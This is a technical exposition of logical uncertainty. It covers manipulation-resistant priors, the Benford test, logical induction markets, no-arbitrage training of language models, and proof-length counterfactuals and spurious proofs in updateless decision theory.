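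Write μ(A) for the weight of A, its chance of coming up in a single draw. As long as the published proofs do not settle A by truth tables, the next sentence is A with a chance of at least μ(A), since discarding other sentences can only raise it. The same goes for "not A". Therefore

μ(A) ≤ P(A) ≤ 1 − μ(¬A).

The bound holds even after an adversary has chosen a million proofs to publish, because published proofs can remove sentences from the draw but never change the relative weights of those that remain. A therefore keeps its chance of being drawn next. The 2016 theorem does not apply because it assumes that "not A" guarantees the evidence. Here the evidence is that "A implies B" is the nth sentence on the list, and "not A" does not guarantee that, although it does make "A implies B" true.

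For example, suppose A and ¬A have weight 0.1 each, B₁ and ¬B₁ have 0.2 each, B₂ and ¬B₂ have 0.1 each, and so on, with the weight halving for each successive B. These weights add up to 1 if the implications have weights too small to matter. At the start, A and all the Bs behave like independent fair coins.

Suppose "A implies B₁" is the first proof to arrive. Of the draws that bear on A, the first is A with probability 1/6, ¬A with 1/6, B₁ with 1/3 and ¬B₁ with 1/3. Drawing ¬A or ¬B₁ keeps A off the list. After B₁ is drawn, the implication no longer constrains A, so A returns to even odds. Therefore P(A) = 1/6 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. With these weights, this happens to equal the result of ordinary conditioning, but further proofs have less and less effect.

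| Implications published | P(A), conditioning on their truth | P(A), conditioning on their place in the list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.260 |
| 3 | 0.111 | 0.229 |
| 4 | 0.059 | 0.214 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.201 |

The last column never falls below 0.2, which is well above the guaranteed floor of 0.1.

The probabilities also converge, whatever order the proofs arrive in. Take a sentence A that no proof ever settles, with weight 0.01, and choose a finite set of sentences large enough that the sentences outside it have total weight below 0.0001. The process has about a 99% chance of drawing A before it draws anything outside the set. Once A is drawn, it is either on the list or in conflict with it, so sentences outside the set have little effect on P(A). A new proof can change P(A) noticeably only by ruling out some combination of truth values within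 the set. There are finitely many combinations, so this can happen only finitely often. The same argument works for any smaller threshold of change, with a larger set.

The limit depends on which statements eventually get proofs, not on their order. If every theorem of PA eventually appears, the limit is coherent over PA. At each stage, a program can compute the current probabilities to any accuracy, because it can check consistency with truth tables and can calculate in advance how many draws will almost certainly be enough to settle A. But no program can compute how close the current probabilities are to their limit.

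### What the repair costs

The floor protects very few sentences. Weights add up to at most 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a weight of 0.01 or more. A reader of Demski's comic correctly objected that for any price range narrower than 0 to 1, the prices of all but finitely many sentences can still swing across it. This matters most for families of similar statements, such as the instances of a general law, because only the few with short names get much protection. Convergence guarantees that the swings die out, but only after an unknown number of proofs.

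The larger drawback is that Eisenstat's update learns less from the sentences it conditions on. Conditioning on "these sentences came first" amounts to restarting the process with those sentences already on the list. In the earlier four-sentence example, the update on ¬q therefore gives p a probability of 4/7 instead of 9/19. This makes conditioning on a statement equivalent to adding it as an axiom, but only by adopting the weaker of the two updates. Suppose the rival publishes 100 outputs of a program, 30 of them 1s. No truth table connects these with the 101st output, and the process is about as likely to draw "the output is 1" as its negation, so the price stays near 50 cents.

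For the same reason, the bettor never detects the rival's strategy. Even after a thousand proofs of the form "A implies B", the next proof is still a fresh draw with the original weights under this prior. In the discussion below the comic, a commenter compares this to seeing only blue blocks and still expecting the original mixture of red and blue. The way the prior avoids manipulation is also called "a bit cheaty" in that discussion, which seems fair, since the bettor draws no inferences from which proofs the rival chooses.

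Checking truth tables also takes a lot of computation, since the table for a formula with 1,000 variables has 2^1000 rows. A bettor who respects every truth table can never be unsure about such a formula, unlike Pettigrew's student, who can be unsure about one with a four-row table.

*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* tries to restore pattern learning. It keeps a pool of randomly drawn programs, each of which reads a list of sentences and accepts or rejects it within a time limit. One program might reject any list that contains both "machine T printed S" and "not S", which amounts to trusting T. When the process draws a sentence φ, it removes programs that time out or that reject both φ and ¬φ. If the remaining programs in favor of φ have three times the weight of those in favor of ¬φ, the process adds φ with probability 3/4 and ¬φ otherwise, then removes the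 programs that favored the sentence it didn't add. A program whose rule the real proofs obey would never leave the pool, while competing programs would gradually be removed.

The post offers this as a sketch, and a later note in the post identifies a gap. A sound rule can lead the process to a list where it has to reject both φ and ¬φ, and the process then removes the rule. So the bettor may trust the rule for the next proof while being nearly certain that it will eventually fail.

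Another option is to give up Bayesian conditioning on proofs. Demski had wanted conditioning because a bettor's present self should approve of how its future self will respond to a proof. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence* (2016), written a month after the theorem, he concluded that this approval requires less than he had assumed, only that the present self would adopt the future self's price on learning it. The future price then has to equal today's conditional probability only if the present self can already work out how the future self will respond, which a bettor with limited time usually can't. Logical induction doesn't require the two to be equal. Its prices can still be swayed at any finite time, but they converge, and in 2018 Demski still called it "the gold standard for logical uncertainty".

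## Letting traders set the probabilities

Eisenstat's prior resists manipulation partly because it learns so little. For example, it never learns how often a program outputs a 1. Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) treat learning such a frequency as a minimum requirement for any method and propose a test for it in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*.

The Benford test uses a sequence of enormous powers of 3, written 3↑ⁿ3. The first is 3³ = 27, and the second is 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of exponents with that many 3s, and nobody is ever likely to learn its first digit. Benford's law still gives a sensible price for "the first digit is a 1". Under this law, which holds for many collections of numbers and provably for the powers of 3, the leading digit is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d). About 30.1% of the powers of 3 start with a 1 and 4.6% with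 a 9. A method passes the test if it runs within a set time limit and its price for "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1" tends to log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301, as n grows.

A program could pass by having 0.301 written into it. The generalized test therefore covers every "irreducible pattern", which is an infinite set of provable or refutable statements that a program can recognize quickly and whose answers look like tosses of a biased coin. More exactly, the set has probability p if no quick program can pick out a part of it with a noticeably different frequency. If a program of k bits picks out m of the statements and a share r of them are theorems, then r must satisfy

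|r − p| < c k √(log log m) / √m

for some constant c. The right-hand side shrinks about as slowly as the luck of a real coin does. Longer programs get more leeway, since there are more of them and some will hit on a lucky selection. Real coin tosses satisfy the condition with probability 1. That the first digits of 3↑ⁿ3 satisfy it is an assumption, though a natural one.

### Searching for the right reference class

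To price statement number N, the 2015 algorithm looks for a class of similar statements whose frequency it can trust. Each class is given by a short program that accepts N along with other statements. The algorithm tests every candidate price P among 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1:

1. Take a program Y as an objection to P.
2. Take a program X as a reply, and keep only the statements that both programs accept.
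3. Go through these statements in order, searching for a proof or refutation of each, and stop at the first one that the search cannot settle in time. Let Q be the number settled and F the share of them that are theorems.
4. Score the pair as the larger of X's length and |F − P| √Q / (Y's length × √(log log Q)).
5. Score each objection by the reply that leaves it weakest, and each price by its strongest objection. Output the price with the lowest score.

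Suppose a 10-bit program Z recognizes the statements about first digits, and the search has settled a million of them. If someone proposes a price of 0.5, Z is a good objection. Against a reply that accepts everything, the second part of its score is 0.199 × 1,000 / (10 × 1.62), or about 12. After 100 million settled statements, it is about 117. A reply could lower this by picking out a sparser class with fewer settled statements, but only finitely many programs are short enough to keep the score low, and each of their classes eventually has enough settled statements to make the score high. If the price is 0.301, Z can serve as the reply, and the definition of an irreducible pattern then keeps the score below a fixed constant for every objection. The algorithm's price therefore tends to 0.301.

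This takes about N⁴ times as long as running one program up to its time limit. The algorithm also considers only programs shorter than log N bits, so it ignores a 20-bit program until about the millionth statement.

Garrabrant and colleagues could not show that the prices are logically coherent. The prices of ψ, "not not ψ", "not not not not ψ" and so on tend to 1 if ψ is a theorem, but it is unclear whether they converge at all if ψ is undecidable. They end by asking whether any method can both pass the generalized test and converge to a coherent assignment along such lists.

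### A market in unproved statements

Logical induction combines learned frequencies with coherence in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues, in *Logical Induction*, replace the single prior with a market, in which a proof search supplies theorems and programs bet on what it will find. The market has three parts:

- **The proof search.** By day n it has published a finite list of theorems, for example all those with PA proofs of at most n characters.
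- **The prices.** Each day the market posts a price between 0 and 1 dollar for a ticket on every sentence.
- **The traders.** A trader is a program that, on day n, takes time polynomial in n to write down a rule. The rule states how many tickets to buy or sell, depending on the prices so far, including today's.

Each day, a trader's cash and tickets have a value under every assignment of true and false that truth tables allow, given the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed floor but rise without limit. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

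A trader can profit from statements that no proof ever settles. Suppose it buys ten tickets on φ at 20 cents each and ten on ψ at 30 cents each, for 5 dollars in all. If a proof of "φ or ψ" then appears, the tickets are worth at least 10 dollars in every remaining truth assignment, even if both φ and ψ are undecidable.

Traders' orders must change continuously with the price. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If orders could jump, a trader could buy one ticket at any price below 50 cents, sell one at any other price, and profit whatever price the market posted. Under the rule, a trader that switches from buying to selling does neither at some price in between.

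### One day with one trader

Suppose the earlier tickets on A, "the digit is a 7", and B, "the digit is not a 7", cost a and b dollars, and the day's only trader follows the rule "buy 10 × (1 − a − b) tickets on each", where a negative number means selling.

| Price of A | Price of B | Order for each ticket | Money now | Payout later | Sure profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 70 cents | buy 2 | pays $1.60 | receives $2 | 40 cents |
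| 40 cents | 80 cents | sell 2 | receives $2.40 | pays $2 | 40 cents |
| 10 cents | 90 cents | none | none | none | none |

The market has the trader's rule before it posts any prices, so it can choose prices at which the rule earns nothing. Suppose we add the number of tickets ordered to each ticket's price and cut off the result at 0 and 1. At 10 and 70 cents, the order for two tickets raises both prices to a dollar. At 10 and 90 cents, the trader orders nothing, so the prices don't change. Because the orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, if the trader trades at all, it buys only at a dollar and sells only at zero, and neither can make a profit.

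This trader makes the two prices add up to a dollar but doesn't determine what each one is, so 95 and 5 cents would do as well as 10 and 90. Suppose a second trader orders 10 × (0.10 − a) tickets on A and none on B. The total order for B is zero only if the prices add up to a dollar, and the order for A is then zero only if A costs 10 cents. The prices therefore stop changing only at 10 cents for A and 90 cents for B.

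A program can find such prices only approximately. Garrabrant and colleagues have it search for prices that limit the trader's gain on day n to at most 2^-n dollars, whatever turns out to be true. The trader can therefore gain at most one dollar over all days.

### Combining every efficient trader

The criterion concerns infinitely many traders, so the construction merges them into one. It lists all efficient traders and includes one more of them each day. For trader number k and each whole-dollar budget b, it scales down the trades so that they can never lose more than b dollars, and gives the result a weight of 2^-(k+b). The weighted sum of these trades is the combined trader, and the market sets its prices against it.

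The combined trader never gains as much as a dollar. Its losing members can lose at most two dollars in total, the sum of b × 2^-(k+b) over all k and b. So trader k with budget b can never gain more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the tenth trader with a budget of one dollar, the limit is 6,144 dollars. Every efficient trader with bounded losses has such a limit, so none can exploit the market.

The traders' weights halve with each place on the list, much as a program's weight under the universal prior halves with each extra bit of length, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as similar in style to Solomonoff's. However, a trader can decline to trade on most statements, while a program under the universal prior has to predict every bit of the sequence.

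A trader therefore needs only one pattern to correct the prices that pattern covers. Suppose a trader buys one ticket on a sentence of the form "φ or not φ" whenever the price is below 90 cents, then waits for the proof before buying another. It never has more than 90 cents at risk and gains at least 10 cents each time. If it is tenth on the list, it can complete at most about 61,000 purchases. The actual proof smooths out the 90-cent threshold. The same argument works for 99 cents, so the prices tend to a dollar.

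The trader never bets on the digits of π, so it doesn't matter how well it could predict them, whereas both hypotheses in Slepnev's mixture had to predict every bit. A trader that predicts irregular statements well also can't use its profits to keep other prices wrong forever, because the trader that knows the pattern would keep betting against it.

### What the criterion guarantees

The same kind of trade works for every quickly computable sequence of theorems. The price of the nth theorem on day n tends to a dollar, even if its proof will not appear for another 10^n days. If PA proves that exactly one of several statements is true for each n, the sum of their prices on day n tends to a dollar. These results include everything that inductive coherence requires.

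Logical induction also learns frequencies, which inductive coherence does not require. If tickets on remote digits of π cost 5 cents each but a tenth of them paid out, a trader could buy 1,000 for 50 dollars and collect about 100 dollars. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price on day n tends to p if the statements are pseudorandom with frequency p. Statements are pseudorandom in this sense if each is provable or refutable and no selection rule a trader could use, including rules based on past prices, picks out infinitely many of them with a different frequency. If the digits of π and the leading digits of 3↑ⁿ3 are as unpredictable as they look, the prices tend to 10 cents and 30.1 cents.

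Late answers weaken the guarantees but do not remove them. No algorithm can match the total score of every adviser when answers arrive late, but the criterion does not require this. It counts open bets at their worst possible value, so a trader with 10 dollars can hold at most 100 ten-cent tickets until some of them settle. An adviser that would need a million open bets to show its advantage does not count as exploiting the market.

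The criterion guarantees only that the average gap between price and truth comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again. One of the paper's examples shows that the average can keep swinging. Its statements come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and every statement in a block is the same claim, that a particular extremely remote digit of π is even. Fifty cents is a sensible price for each, but if the tenth block turns out true, a billion statements in a row were true at that price. The average gap does tend to zero on any selection of statements sparse enough for each answer to be available before the next prediction.

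The price of each sentence converges. A rival can keep a Bayesian bettor's price swinging between 11 and 89 cents through its choice of proofs, but if a market price kept swinging like this, an efficient trader could make 78 cents on every swing. The criterion therefore allows many swings but not infinitely many. The limiting prices form a coherent assignment of probabilities.

The price of an undecidable sentence never converges to zero or a dollar. Suppose a trader spends 50 cents on a ticket when the price reaches 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it reaches 25, and so on, spending at most a dollar in total. If the price fell toward zero, the trader would accumulate more and more tickets, each worth a dollar in any assignment where the sentence is true. Such assignments would always remain possible, because the sentence can't be disproved. The limiting price is at least a constant times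 2^-ℓ, where ℓ is the length of the shortest program that prints the sentence.

The criterion also eases the conflict between conditioning on an axiom and adding it to the theory, which gave different probabilities under Demski's priors. Dividing the price of "φ and ψ" by the price of ψ gives conditional prices that satisfy the criterion for the theory with ψ added. One can even start with a market that has no axioms and condition it on PA's. The two methods need not give the same prices, but both have the same guarantees. The definition caps the ratio at 100%, because early on "φ and ψ" might cost 12 cents while ψ costs 1 cent, which would give a conditional price of 1,200%.

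### Dominating the universal prior

The limiting prices can also predict ordinary data. Add new symbols b₁, b₂ and so on to the language, about which the axioms say nothing, and let them stand for the bits of a sequence. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is a constant C above 0 such that, for every finite string,

limiting price of the string > C × universal prior's weight for the string.

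This inequality is what "dominates the universal semimeasure in the limit" means. If C is 2^-100, the limiting prices lose at most 100 bits more than the universal prior on any sequence, however long. The limiting prices are those the market approaches over infinitely many days, and they are as uncomputable as the universal prior. The inequality does not cover the prices on a particular day, such as day 1,000.

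The universal prior does not dominate the limiting prices in return. Like the modified Demski prior, the limiting prices give positive probability to an entire infinite list of consistent axioms, while the universal prior's weight on answers consistent with PA falls to zero. Garrabrant and colleagues say this is why conditioning the universal prior on more of PA's axioms each day cannot produce approximately coherent beliefs. Computing the conditional probabilities means dividing by a number that tends to zero, and nothing keeps the results reasonable as that number shrinks.

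### What the market costs

The criterion does not constrain the prices on any particular day. A market that satisfies it would still do so if every price on the 23rd day were set to zero, or if the prices of the first 10^100 days were replaced. The criterion therefore does not guarantee that today's price for a single ticket on the 10^100th digit of π is anywhere near ten cents. The theorem about frequencies covers the tail of an infinite sequence of such questions. For this one question, the criterion requires only that the price eventually reach the ticket's true value.

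No program can compute how long to wait either. Suppose a program could compute, for every sentence and every margin, a day after which the price must stay within that margin of a dollar if the sentence is a theorem. It could then test any sentence by searching for a proof while checking whether the price is ever outside a margin after the day computed for that margin. If the sentence is a theorem, the search finds a proof. If not, its limiting price is below a dollar, so the check eventually fails for some small enough margin. The program would therefore decide which sentences are theorems, which is impossible.

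The limits on traders' profits do not help much in practice. The tenth trader on the list can gain at most 6,144 dollars, but the limit for the thousandth is above 10^301 dollars, and a useful trader could easily be much further down a list of all programs.

Setting the prices is also extremely slow. The construction tries lists of prices one after another and checks each against every assignment of truth values to the statements traded that day. With 100 statements, there are about 10^30 assignments and 10^200 lists of prices in whole cents. Garrabrant and colleagues call the construction "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They leave its total running time unspecified because it depends on the order in which the program lists traders and prices. Admitting only traders that finish within, say, n² steps would make the market faster, but it would miss more patterns.

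The reflective predictor has Kusum's explicit error bound, but it needs an uncomputable oracle and immediate answers. A logical inductor is computable and works even when answers are delayed, though it has no comparable bound.

### Smaller markets

Logical induction does not decide which statements are worth thinking about. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) pairs it with the "boundedly rational inductive agent", a related market that gives each decision to the trader who bids the most for it. The paper describes both criteria as precise versions of the efficient market hypothesis. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, suggests having traders set a probability for the sentence "the opponent cooperates" when no proof about the opponent's program is available yet.

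*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) reduces the idea to a finite list of statements and traders that can combine only a few of them at a time. Suppose at most one of three statements can be true, and a ticket that pays $1 if its statement is true costs 50 cents. Any two tickets together cost $1, so a trader limited to two statements has no sure profit. A trader that can use all three sells one ticket on each, collects $1.50 and owes at most $1. For any fixed limit on the number of statements, a program can check for such profits in polynomial time. Checking whether the prices on the whole list are coherent is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently for every long list.

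Dragonevskiy uses these traders to test and train language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, treating a model's confidence in a statement as its price. The traders could make a sure profit of up to 15 cents per dollar staked by asking the same question in different formats or negating it. Training against the traders cut the profit from negations by a factor of about 100. But half of the training runs ended with uninformative answers, and preventing this required an extra term that rewarded calibration.

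The collapse occurs because charging 50 cents for every statement and 50 cents for its negation leaves no sure profit from trading the pair, and Dragonevskiy's traders count only profits that are certain immediately. In logical induction, a trader can also buy tickets on a sequence of theorems at 50 cents each and hold them until the theorems are proved, so a market that charged 50 cents for everything would fail the criterion.

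## Predicting another program from the lengths of proofs

All the methods so far can price a statement about what another program will do. Let A and B be programs that play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and write A() and B() for their outputs, which are either C for "cooperate" or D for "defect". Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, use these payoffs for A:

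| | B() = C | B() = D |
|---|---|---|
| A() = C | 2 | 0 |
| A() = D | 3 | 1 |

The statement "B() = C" has the form "program f outputs x", so PA can prove or disprove it if B halts. We assume that PA is sound, meaning it proves only true statements, so once a search finds a proof of B's move, all the probability goes to the move B actually makes. Until then, a market or a random consistent theory can provide a probability.

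This probability is not enough for A to choose a move. Suppose B is an exact copy of A, so their outputs always match. A gets 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. But if A treats the probability of "B() = C" as a fixed number p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so A defects and gets 1. To do better, A needs one probability for B's cooperation if A cooperates and another if A defects.

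### Proofs that start from A's move

Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* gets such conditional predictions from a proof search. A looks for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if A() = x, then the payoff is u", then makes the move with the highest u it has found. If B is a copy of A, PA easily proves that cooperating gives 2 and defecting gives 1, so A cooperates. Neither proof requires running A, because both use only the payoff table and the fact that A and B return the same output.

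A makes only one move, so all but one of the premises are false, and in logic "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. If A cooperates, then "if A() = D, the payoff is 1" and "if A() = D, the payoff is a million" are both true. Slepnev points out that a proof that overstates a move's payoff cannot make A choose that move. If A defected because of a proof that the payoff is a million, the premise would be true, and PA would have proved a falsehood. This argument does not rule out a proof that understates the payoff of a move that A then rejects.

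### Drawing proofs at random

At the September 2013 MIRI workshop, Slepnev and Christiano replaced the search for a single proof with a random draw. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* states the rule for payoffs, but it works the same way for B's moves:

1. Draw a random proof in PA, with shorter proofs more likely. Discard it if it is invalid.
2. Keep it only if it proves "if A() = x, then B() = y" for the given x and some y.
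3. Let P(B() = y | A() = x) be the share of the kept proofs that end in "B() = y".

Suppose that a proof of n bits comes up with probability 2^-n, that B always cooperates, and that A defects and collects 3. What would B have done if A had cooperated? Suppose there are two relevant proofs:

- A 20-bit proof reads B's program, finds that it outputs C in every case, and concludes "if A() = C, then B() = C".
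- A 23-bit proof works out that A() = D. The premise "A() = C" is then false, so the proof can conclude "if A() = C, then B() = D".

The longer proof is 2³ = 8 times less likely to come up, so the probabilities are 8/9 for B() = C and 1/9 for B() = D. The expected payoff from cooperating is 8/9 × 2 + 1/9 × 0 = 16/9, or about 1.78. The premise that A defects is true, so every valid proof from it ends in B's actual move, C. B() = C therefore has probability 1, and A's expected payoff from defecting is 3. A defects, as we assumed.

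Real proofs would be much longer, but only the difference in length matters. If both proofs were a thousand bits longer, the probabilities would still be 8/9 and 1/9. Slepnev and Christiano first considered giving each implication a probability based on the length of its own proof, but in a complicated problem every relevant proof might be long.

They compare the method to how people guess at mathematics. Someone who expects a proof to exist becomes less confident after trying a couple of obvious approaches without success.

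Unlike most of the probabilities in the earlier sections, these have a known error bound if at least one relevant proof exists. A program can check proofs in order of length and keep track of the total weight r that it hasn't checked. If the relevant proofs found so far have total weight W, no share can be off by more than r/(W + r). But the bound may take a very long time to become useful. A 20-bit proof comes up about once in a million draws, and a 1,000-bit proof about once in 10^301.

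### Spurious proofs

The 23-bit proof is spurious. It validly proves "if A cooperated, B would defect", but only by first proving that A does not cooperate. The same method would prove any other conclusion about what B would do if A cooperated.

Besides distorting probabilities, spurious proofs can determine what an agent does, which Benson-Tilsen (2014) studies in *UDT with Known Search Order*. Updateless decision theory (UDT) is Wei Dai's proposal that an agent should evaluate each possible policy by supposing that its own algorithm follows it, without first updating on its observations. In the simplest case, a program A can take $5 or $10 and searches for proofs about what each choice would give. The argument uses Löb's theorem, which states that if PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ", PA also proves φ.

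1. Suppose PA proves that A takes the $5.
2. PA then proves that A does not take the $10, and so it also proves "if A takes the $10, A gets $0".
3. If A finds this proof before the proof that taking the $10 gives $10, it compares $5 with $0 and takes the $5.
4. So if PA proves that A takes the $5, A does take the $5. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, and by Löb's theorem it proves that A takes the $5.

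A therefore takes the $5, and every proof it used is valid. Step 3 works only if PA can prove enough about the order in which A finds proofs. Benson-Tilsen concludes that this kind of self-knowledge is dangerous for an agent that decides by proof search.

To see how much the order matters, Benson-Tilsen gives the agent an oracle that answers whether PA proves a given statement. For each move, the agent tests the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that PA proves. Its choice depends only on the true payoffs and on which payoff it tests first for each move. For example, it takes the $5 bill if it first tests $5 for that bill and $0 for the $10 bill, but it takes the $10 bill if it first tests $10 for both. Benson-Tilsen proves that testing the highest possible payoff first for every move is the only order that guarantees the best result. With this order, a spurious proof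 can only make the agent record the highest possible payoff for a move, and the payoff recorded for the move the agent makes is always true.

This order has the same effect as a rule that Vladimir Nesov had proposed, known as "playing chicken with the universe". In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, which Slepnev and Nesov developed in 2011, the agent first checks whether PA proves that it will not make some move, and if so, it makes that move at once. Since PA is sound, it cannot prove that the agent won't make a move, and without such a proof there is no spurious proof about that move.

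The rule solves the $5 and $10 problem only by blocking the agent's knowledge about itself. Benson-Tilsen finds it unclear whether such an agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own program. The rule also needs the oracle, since an ordinary program can only rule out proofs that it has time to check.

The rule also doesn't help when A considers what some other program could have done. Slepnev warned that A would "fail miserably" if it reasoned about B's choices in this way. Soares and Fallenstein give an example in which the moves High, Med and Low have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and the program under study always outputs Low. PA proves that the program never outputs Med, so it also proves "if the program outputs Med, the payoff is 3". A search that tries Med before High then returns Med as the best move.

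### When the spurious proof is the shorter one

Weighting proofs by length is meant to suppress spurious proofs without an oracle. In simple problems, a natural proof needs only facts about B's program and the payoffs, while a spurious proof must first establish what A does, usually by running A. If A runs for a million steps, the spurious proof is very long and has almost no weight.

A natural proof that is only moderately shorter than a spurious one can be enough for A to cooperate. Suppose again that B is a copy of A and that the natural proof of "if A() = C, then B() = C" is 20 bits long. If there were also a 23-bit spurious proof that B would defect, cooperating would still be worth 16/9, more than the 1 from defecting. A would then cooperate, which would make the spurious proof's conclusion false, so no such proof can exist. A 19-bit spurious proof would leave only a third of the weight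 on B() = C. Cooperating would then be worth 2/3, so A would defect and the spurious proof would be valid. In this game, spurious proofs make A defect only if they outweigh the natural ones.

A valid proof can lead an agent to choose a worse move. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev describes an agent that receives 5 for move 1 and 10 for any other move, and that acts on any valid proof that a certain move is best. A second program supplies the proof by searching for a proof of X, the statement "move 1 gives 5, and if the agent does not make move 1, it gets at most 5". If X is provable, the second program finds the proof, the agent makes move 1, and X is true. By Löb's theorem, X is therefore provable, so the agent makes move 1 and gets 5 instead of 10.

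If a long calculation is added before the payoff of 10, the natural proof that the other move is better has to work through it, but the spurious proof can ignore it. If the natural proof grows to 1,000 bits and the spurious one is 990 bits long, the spurious one gets 1024/1025 of the weight.

Garrabrant nevertheless later conjectured that if PA proves "if x, then y" much more briefly than "if x, then not y", then y really would follow from x. The conjecture relied on intuition because "really would follow" has no agreed definition. Eisenstat refuted it in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. In the counterexample, move 2 pays 5, and move 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent makes move 1 if PA proves that move 1 would pay 10, and otherwise makes move 2.

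PA is consistent, so it seems clear that move 1 would have paid 10. But PA proves that it would have paid 0:

1. Assume that the agent makes move 1 and the payoff is not 0. PA must then be consistent.
2. The agent makes move 1 only if PA proves that this move pays 10. PA can verify that such a proof exists, so it also proves that the agent makes move 1, and therefore that the payoff is 10.
3. So PA proves the assumption in step 1. Since PA is consistent, it stays consistent when we add the assumption to it.
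4. PA with the assumption therefore proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do that, so the assumption contradicts PA.

This proof never establishes that the agent makes move 2, so it is not spurious in the usual way. According to Eisenstat, the problem is that it works backwards, from the agent's move to the proof search that caused it. If the agent searches only proofs of length up to n, the misleading proof is roughly log n long, while any proof that move 1 has a payoff of 10 must be longer than n. A prediction based on random proofs would therefore put nearly all the weight on the wrong payoff.

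*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to fix the idea by adding "PA is consistent" to the premises before comparing lengths. The proof that move 1 yields 10 is then only a few lines long, while a proof that it yields 0 has to use Gödel's theorem. But Eisenstat found a counterexample to this version as well.

*Counterfactual Induction* (2019) builds values based on proof length into a market like the one in logical induction, and finds that they need not behave like probabilities. Suppose exactly one of four events must happen, and every group of one, two or three events has a value of about 1/2. Under any probability distribution, the probabilities of the four groups of three add up to 3, because each event belongs to three of them. Their values add up to only about 2, so a trader could make a sure profit against a market whose prices were probabilities. Slepnev and Christiano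 avoid this for B's individual moves by dividing by the total weight, but they have no rule for combinations of moves.

Proof length is therefore a useful rule of thumb in simple games, but it does not define what another program would have done.

### A coin toss inside mathematics

Slepnev and Christiano were working on a variant of counterfactual mugging in which the false premise is about mathematics. In the original problem, a reliable predictor named Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 after tails. Before the toss, the expected value of being an agent that pays is half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950. After the coin lands tails, paying only loses the agent $100.

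Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaces the coin with a digit of π. Omega asks for the $100 if the 10,000th digit is even and considers paying the $10,000 if it is odd. An agent that cannot compute the digit is in the same position as an agent before the coin toss. If an agent has computed the digit and found that it is even, it knows that the $10,000 was never possible.

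Slepnev argues in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) that even this second agent should pay. Suppose a program that can't yet compute the digit has to write a successor that can, and will collect whatever the successor wins. The only relevant choice is whether the successor pays when Omega asks. Writing one that pays is a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, which is an excellent bet if the two are equally likely. A program that bets on digits of π at all should therefore write a successor that pays, even though the demand, for a successor that can compute the digit, amounts to "pay me because 2 + 2 = 4".

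If the digit is odd, Omega also has to predict what the agent would have done after verifying that the digit was even. A commenter objected that this question has no clear meaning, because an agent that checked the digit correctly would have found it odd. Slepnev answered with an early form of the rule about proof lengths. If the proof that an even digit implies that the agent pays is much shorter than the proof that it implies that the agent refuses, Omega should conclude that the agent would pay.

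Another objection in the discussion was that the digit might have a very short proof, so that the agent could not arrange a shorter one about its own behavior. Slepnev replied that a fact counts as a coin toss only if it is harder to prove than simple facts about the agent. Nobody would have agreed in advance to bet on a statement as easy to settle as 1 = 0.

### Theories not yet known to be inconsistent

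At the workshop, Slepnev wanted a prior that preserves the ignorance of an agent's creators, who could not compute the billionth digit of π. Such a prior must give weight to theories like "PA plus 'the billionth digit of π is even'", even if the digit is odd. The group first tried to extend Fallenstein and Christiano's coin flips to locally consistent theories, but gave this up because the procedure could get stuck.

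The second attempt gave each theory a quality between 0 and 1. Each theory settles every statement but may be inconsistent, and its quality is the probability that it passes a randomly chosen consistency test. A statement has the quality of the best theory that contains it. "If x, then y" counts as true if "x and y" has the same quality as x.

For example, suppose the billionth digit is odd. A theory in which the digit is even must contradict some step in the long calculation of the digit, and perhaps fails 1% of the tests. If the theory also includes "the agent refuses to pay", which contradicts the agent's short program, it might fail 20%. The best theory in which the digit is even therefore has quality 0.99 and includes "the agent pays", as desired.

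The definition gives conflicting answers when the premise leaves a question open. Adding either "PA is consistent" or its negation to PA gives a consistent theory, so both extensions have quality 1. This makes "if PA, then PA is consistent" and "if PA, then PA is inconsistent" both true. The group had no way to divide the weight between two such answers.

Random proofs can be used to predict the agent. Two theories, PA plus "the billionth digit is even" and PA plus "the billionth digit is odd", each get weight 1/2. The prediction comes from drawing a theory and then a random valid proof in it. One of the theories is inconsistent and proves everything, but a proof that exploits the contradiction has to include a calculation of the digit. If the calculation takes a million bits and a direct proof about the agent takes 30, proofs from the contradiction have practically no weight.

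Short proofs in the "even" theory show that an agent that pays loses $100, and those in the "odd" theory show that it gains $10,000. The average is a gain of $4,950, so the agent pays when Omega asks, even if it can compute the digit by then.

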